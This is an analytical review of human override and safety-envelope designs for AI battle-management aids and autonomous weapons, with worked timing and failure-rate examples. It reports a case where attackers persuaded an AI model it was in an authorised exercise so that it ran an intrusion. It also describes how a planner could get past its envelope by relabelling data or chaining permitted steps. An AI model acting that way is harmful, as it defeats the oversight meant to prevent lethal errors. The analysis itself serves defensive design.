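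The published logic is flawed because it treats both overrides as a single switch that reverses the governor's setting. Suppose an operator uses the switch to stop a shot, and a moment later new data lead the governor to forbid the shot as well. Taken literally, the logic would reverse the new setting and enable the weapon. The two-person procedure should prevent this, but separate commands for "stop" and "fire anyway" would remove the risk.

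Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the laws of war protect such places. The scenario was based on a 2006 case in which US forces declined to bomb a Taliban funeral. The team assumed the drone could tell fighters from civilians, which is the hardest part of the problem.

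The team designed the overrides but did not test them. It built part of the software that briefs operators on the rules before a mission. An experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. This test did not show whether a briefing changes what operators do.

Arkin and colleagues also kept neural networks and similar methods out of the governor. Its rules could change only between missions, and the operator had to be told about every change. In *A process to enforce ethical requirements of autonomous systems at runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues propose a comparable subsystem for autonomous systems in general. It covers social and cultural rules as well as legal ones.

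### How a battle-management aid could fail

The Naval Postgraduate School study by Cruz and colleagues opens with a fictional scene on a destroyer. A young officer gets an on-screen prompt to decide whether to engage a missile heading for an aircraft carrier. The officer doubts the warning, telephones the captain and says "Wait." The ship's laser fires anyway, because the missile has crossed a preset threshold, and destroys it about 1.1 nautical miles from the carrier.

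Although the story presents the outcome as a success, the screen seemed to put the officer in the loop while the weapon behaved as if the officer were on the loop. If the track had been a returning jet, the officer would have been right to hesitate, but hesitating would have made no difference. A display should therefore show what will happen if nobody answers.

Cruz and colleagues then work through three invented scenarios:

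- In a nuclear missile attack on the United States, the crew's standing procedures and the software recommend different responses.
- A destroyer's software has seen many harmless swarms of drones and fails to recognise a hostile one.
- At an airfield, a higher-level aid gives priority to enemy bombers, while the local aid gives priority to the cruise missiles they have launched.

They find 29 ways for the aids to fail. Nineteen involve how the systems operate together, 15 involve errors in the AI's programming, and eight involve interaction between people and machines, with some failures in more than one group. They attribute only two to an enemy's actions. Two is probably too few, because their own example of an enemy sending harmless drones to mislead the software shows how an attack could cause several of the others.

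The team rated corrupt or incorrect data a high risk, and the destroyer and airfield scenarios high overall. It based these ratings on judgment and acknowledged that it could not quantify the risks. The report describes a conflict between two aids as unlikely in one passage and gives it a medium-high likelihood in another. The list of risks is useful for finding what to test, but it does not show how often failures would occur.

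Cruz and colleagues built a computer model of the steps in an engagement. They concluded that the firing stage needed a manual override, which they left for future models. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) summarises the wider study, which groups possible remedies into inherently safe designs, safety margins, ways to fail safely and operating procedures.

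In a later paper from the same school, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) propose a separate software "sidecar" to hold the rules about what an undersea drone must never do. Engineers could then update the mission software as often as they liked, provided they tested each version against the same rules. They applied the idea on paper to a representative programme and did not build it.

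### An authority check outside the model

Oktenli starts from a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. Its own restraint failed because the attackers controlled what it was told. Oktenli concludes that the binding check on a weapon should sit outside the model, at the point of action, and preferably depend on hardware the model cannot control.

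Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for a person's approval and abort if none arrived. It could carry out minor, reversible actions by itself, such as moving a sensor. The check would have four possible results: act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. In the story about the destroyer, it would have kept the laser from firing.

The article for the Modern War Institute reports no tests. Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a funding proposal to DARPA, describes tests of a related system that limits a vehicle's authority according to how far it can trust its sensors. It calculates authority as

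*A* = *A*<sub>base</sub> × *G*(*τ*) × *D*(Δ*τ*) × *τ*

where *τ* is trust in the sensors, from 0 to 1. *G* is a gate that depends on that trust, and *D* damps the result when trust changes. Because the system multiplies the terms, very low trust removes nearly all authority whatever the other values are. As authority falls, the vehicle slows to half speed, then to a quarter while it returns home, and finally switches off its motors. A battle manager could use the same idea to require approval for each shot when its sensors become less reliable. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), an earlier technical report by Oktenli, adds the quality of the operator, confidence in the context and the level of threat as inputs.

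In 350 simulation runs, 3.4 percent of the system's actions were unsafe, compared with 18.7 percent for Simplex switching and 42.3 percent for an on-off threshold. The proposal defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the vehicle's current level of authority. A vehicle with its motors off cannot exceed either limit. The proposal does not report how often the vehicle stopped unnecessarily, so it is unclear how much useful work the vehicle gave up to achieve its low rate of unsafe actions.

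Oktenli also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, and found that eight safety properties held in all 48,751 states. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it cannot show that the trust score is right. The score falls when sensor readings conflict, so it might miss a fault that distorts all the readings in the same way, as may have happened with the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

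Oktenli (2026) reports another 250 simulation runs for a drone version. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026) documents the design of a small rover built from $484 in parts. The DARPA proposal calls for 75 physical runs with this rover and sets the maximum acceptable unsafe rate at three times the simulated one, or about 10 percent. These runs would be a reasonable first experiment with a toy-sized vehicle, but they would fall far short of evidence about weapons. They would not test the wait for human approval, which matters most for a battle manager.

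### One engagement from planner to weapon

Suppose the air base has a learned planner and the safeguards these proposals describe. The fast track appears at second 0, and the defenders have until second 48 to order a shot. The other times in this example are invented.

1. **Planner, second 8.** The planner proposes firing one interceptor. It has no direct connection to the launcher and can only send the proposal to the envelope.
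2. **Envelope, second 9.** A separate program checks the weapons control status, any protected corridors, the age of the radar data and the number of interceptors left. The status is "weapons tight" and nobody has identified the track, so the envelope refers the proposal to a person.
3. **Human, seconds 9 to 30.** The operator's screen shows what is missing and how much time remains. The operator checks a second sensor and learns from the airfield that the last jet has landed. At second 30 the operator identifies the track as hostile and approves the shot.
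4. **Link, second 31.** The approval reaches the launcher. It covers one track and one interceptor, and expires at second 48.
5. **Weapon, second 32.** The launcher confirms that the approval is genuine, that it has not expired and that nobody has ordered a hold. It fires, and the interceptor reaches the track at second 42.

The operator supplies the evidence the envelope requires by identifying the track. The shot is then within the limits, so the operator is not overriding the envelope. Firing at a track that was still unidentified would exceed a limit.

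The information on the screen at step 3 may determine whether human approval is a meaningful safeguard. ARI, a US advocacy group, describes an imagined operator who has time to read the software's 94 percent confidence score but not to ask about the other 6 percent. The operator authorises the strike, and the system records that a human approved it. Unlike a score, a list of missing evidence would give the operator something to check.

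Cruz and colleagues point out that a recommendation can become outdated while a crew is still considering it. Without an expiry time, an old approval could still allow a missile launch after the track had turned away or a friendly aircraft had flown into the missile's path.

### Who can order what

The four kinds of order need different levels of authority:

| Order | Who can give it | When it takes effect |
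|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Any operator supervising the engagement | At once |
| Fire within the limits | One authorised operator | When the approval reaches the launcher |
| Fire outside a limit | Two authorised people, in separate messages | After both have seen which limit the shot would break |
| Change a permanent limit | Nobody during an engagement | After testing and review |

The planner cannot give any of these orders, and a hold overrides any order to fire. The launcher therefore needs only one rule: it fires if nobody has ordered a hold and either the shot is within the limits and approved, or two people have authorised an exception.

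A hold can take effect at once because people can usually correct a mistaken one, whereas nobody can reverse a hit on a friendly aircraft. If the operator orders a hold at second 20 and the airfield confirms at second 30 that the jet has landed, the operator can lift the hold and still fire. A hold also requires less evidence, since serious doubt is enough, while firing outside a limit requires a good reason to think the limit is wrong in this case. Requiring a second signature for a hold would delay it when the operator has the least time.

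After second 48, however, a hold lets the track through, and nobody can reverse that either. The on-screen countdown should make this clear. The hold control also needs protection against misuse, because an enemy who could forge the order could stop the base from firing. A physical switch on the operator's console is fast to use and makes the order hard to forge from a distance.

Requiring a second person to approve an exception to the safety envelope helps only if that person can add something to the first person's judgment. The extra approvals on the USS Vincennes added nothing. A superior with access to a different radar would be a much better second check than one looking at a copy of the operator's screen.

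### The timing condition

An override works only if

*t*<sub>detection</sub> + *t*<sub>decision</sub> + *t*<sub>link</sub> + *t*<sub>effect</sub> < *t*<sub>remaining</sub>

A human override must take effect before the action becomes irreversible. The time it takes, measured from the first sign that something is wrong, has four parts: detection (a person notices the sign), decision (that person chooses what to do), link (the order arrives), and effect (the weapon responds).

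Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, say that warnings should come early enough "to enable response before consequence". Oktenli argues that if an action finishes before a human can intervene, the system has in practice acted without authority.

The moment at which an action becomes irreversible depends on the weapon. If crews cannot abort an interceptor in flight, that moment is the launch. If they can, it is the last instant at which destroying the interceptor would still save the aircraft. These invented times show how much the answer can vary:

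| Attempt to stop a mistaken shot | Detection | Decision | Link | Effect | Total | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch planned for 39 seconds later | 5 s | 12 s | 1 s | 1 s | 19 s | 39 s |
| Automatic launch after a 15-second veto period | 5 s | 9 s | 1 s | 1 s | 16 s | 15 s |
| Missile already in flight | 4 s | 3 s | 1 s | 1 s | 9 s | 10 s |

The operator in the second row makes the right decision one second too late. A faster link or a clearer warning might save that second.

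They could also delay the shot. In the air-base example, the operator approved the shot at second 30 but could have waited until second 48, which would have allowed 18 more seconds to discover a mistake. But waiting that long would leave no time for a second shot. If an early shot missed at second 42, the operator would still have six seconds to order another. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall chance to 91 percent.

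A chain that takes 12 seconds on average may still take more than 15 in one engagement out of five, and the override would fail in each of those. Testers should therefore time the whole chain repeatedly and design for the slow cases rather than the average.

### How often both safeguards would fail

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the planner's decisions is unsafe, and the envelope catches 95 percent of the unsafe decisions but wrongly stops 2 percent of the safe ones. A person then catches half of the unsafe decisions that the envelope misses.

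| Per 100,000 decisions | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions by the planner | 100 |
| Unsafe decisions the envelope stops | 95 |
| Safe decisions the envelope stops | 1,998 |
| Unsafe decisions that get past the envelope | 5 |
| Unsafe actions left after the person's check | 2.5 |

The combination reduces unsafe actions from 100 to 2.5, but only 95 of the envelope's 2,093 stops, about one in 22, are justified. The rest are nuisance interventions. The envelope correctly allows about 98 percent of safe decisions, but safe decisions are so much more common than unsafe ones that the remaining 2 percent outnumber the justified stops.

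Having 21 false alarms for every real one is a strong reason not to let one operator release a stopped shot alone, because the operator may start releasing them out of habit. If the operator wrongly released just 5 percent of the 95 justified stops, that would add 4.75 unsafe actions, raising the total from 2.5 to 7.25. Requiring a second person's approval would bring the total back down to about 2.7 if that person made the same mistake equally often but independently, but would make no difference if they always agreed with the operator.

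A person probably catches fewer than the assumed half of the remaining errors. Only about one in 19,600 decisions that pass the envelope is unsafe, and the experiments on supervision suggest that people often miss errors that rare. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, add that supervisors grow tired of alarms.

#### When one fault defeats both

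The calculation also assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the envelope's. Suppose instead that half of the five remaining errors come from bad data that also mislead the person, such as a wrong track label. The person catches none of those 2.5 errors and half of the other 2.5, which leaves 3.75 unsafe actions instead of 2.5. This common-cause failure increases unsafe actions by 50 percent even though each safeguard is as accurate as before.

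Getting back to 2.5 requires either training operators to catch every error they could possibly see or giving them a separate source of data so that they have the same even chance of catching each of the five errors. The second option looks much more achievable.

Designers can look for common causes by asking what the safeguards share:

| Shared part | What one fault could do | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
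| Track label | Mislead the planner, the envelope and the person | Have the envelope read height, speed and position directly, and give the person a second sensor |
| Computer | Stop the envelope and freeze the hold control | Run them on separate hardware |
| Communications link | Block a hold order and an update to the limits | Use a second link, and make every approval expire |
| Design team | Put the same wrong assumption into the planner and its limits | Have a different team write and test the limits |

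Fasano and Silva's proposed sidecar would separate the limits from the mission software. If both ran on the same computer, a hardware fault could still stop them together, which favours Oktenli's hardware check. But neither design would help with a wrong label unless the check had its own source of data.

The share of unsafe decisions the envelope blocks, 95 percent, could also change. Kroll and Berzins warn that a promise of safety within set bounds depends on assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop being true. If new enemy tactics cut the figure to 80 percent, 20 unsafe decisions would reach the person instead of five, and ten would get past both safeguards.

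### When holding fire costs lives

Arkin and Oktenli both favour inaction when in doubt. Arkin's robot can choose inaction because it does not need to defend itself, and Arkin and colleagues argue that it should value civilian lives above its own survival. An air-defence system protects other people, who can die if it does not act.

In the illustration, the envelope prevents 95 unsafe actions and wrongly stops 1,998 safe ones. If each unsafe action would kill as many people as a missile that got through, the envelope would do more harm than good once more than about one in 21 wrongful stops let a missile through. Many wrongful stops would be harmless because the planner could choose another weapon or the crew could still approve the shot, but far fewer would be harmless during a heavy raid.

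When time is very short, Oktenli would have the system abort, but Johnson and colleagues say engagement decisions may have to become more automated to provide an effective defence. Annett and Giordano accept that human involvement causes some delay but argue that it allows better judgment, which helps only if there is enough time to use it.

The better default depends on how likely a track is to be hostile. A commander could therefore set the default in advance for an area, time and type of track, much as US commanders already set a weapons control status.

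Automatic fire is easiest to justify against tracks that no friendly aircraft could produce, such as an object falling at several times the speed of sound. But interference can create a false track with those features, as Hawley believes it did before the F/A-18 shoot-down in 2003. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree before automatic fire would reduce that danger. Oktenli's rule of aborting unless a human approves makes much more sense for a strike on a building, where a delay of several minutes rarely endangers anyone on the attacker's side.

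### Limits an enemy can exploit

An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them, for example by gathering fighters in a cemetery or flying a missile along a protected corridor. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that adversaries will use false data, electronic warfare and changes in their own behaviour to turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

In the decoy swarm attack studied by Cruz and colleagues, an enemy repeatedly sends a few harmless drones towards a ship until the ship's software learns to ignore them, and then sends armed ones. Setting limits outside the learned model helps because the decoys cannot retrain a fixed rule. A rule against firing within 5 kilometres of a hospital will still apply after 100 harmless flights. But an enemy can feed false information to a fixed rule as well as to a learned model.

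Decoys can also exhaust the operators who review the envelope's stops. If decoys raised the share of safe decisions that the envelope wrongly stops from 2 to 10 percent, only one stop in 106 would be justified. At ten seconds per stop, the review time for 100,000 decisions would rise from about 6 hours to 28. The operators might respond by approving everything or asking for looser limits, either of which would help the enemy.

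Requiring a system to abort when it doesn't receive human approval also gives enemies a reason to jam communications, unless a local crew can take over the decision. Global Security Review points out that allied countries give their systems different rules about when to fire, ask a person or stop, and that enemies will look for gaps between them. An attacker might steer towards the sector whose launchers hold fire the longest.

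Keeping the exact limits secret would help for a time, though an enemy could discover many of them by watching what the defenders do. This doesn't justify removing the limits, because an enemy can mislead an unrestricted planner too. But it does mean testers need to play the enemy and attack the envelope itself, a test that Arkin's cemetery scenario did not include.

### Harm from a series of permitted steps

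Oktenli observes that an autonomous system can cause harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. A check that examines each action separately cannot detect this harm. The accidental Patriot launch at the F/A-18 in 2003 came from two such steps: leaving the system in automatic mode and ordering the launchers to ready.

A planner could also use up a base's ammunition without breaking any rules. Suppose the base has 12 interceptors and a rule that allows no more than two per target. The planner follows the rule and sends two at each of six cheap drones, which leaves the base with no interceptors for the cruise missile behind them.

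Oktenli's proposal requires more human authority for more serious actions, but this only partly addresses the risk from actions that may look minor individually and be serious in combination. Checking every possible sequence in advance is impractical, because a planner that chooses among four actions ten times can produce more than a million sequences.

Limits on totals are simpler. The envelope could require the base to keep at least four interceptors in reserve, which would stop the planner after the fourth drone. It could also forbid combinations of settings, such as automatic mode with launchers about to become ready, unless a person confirms the result. Another rule would prevent the planner from changing any data the envelope relies on. Otherwise the planner could relabel an unknown track as hostile in one permitted step and fire at it in the next.

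Limits like these catch only the combinations that someone has anticipated. Holding four interceptors in reserve may also be wrong if a fifth drone is heading for a full barracks. Two people would then have only seconds to authorise an exception.

The problem gets worse when several battle managers share the same weapons. In the airfield scenario, the base has 12 interceptors. One aid might commit eight to the bombers and another might commit eight to the cruise missiles. Each plan alone would leave four in reserve, but together they would require 16. A limit on the total works only if a single envelope counts the shots that both aids propose.
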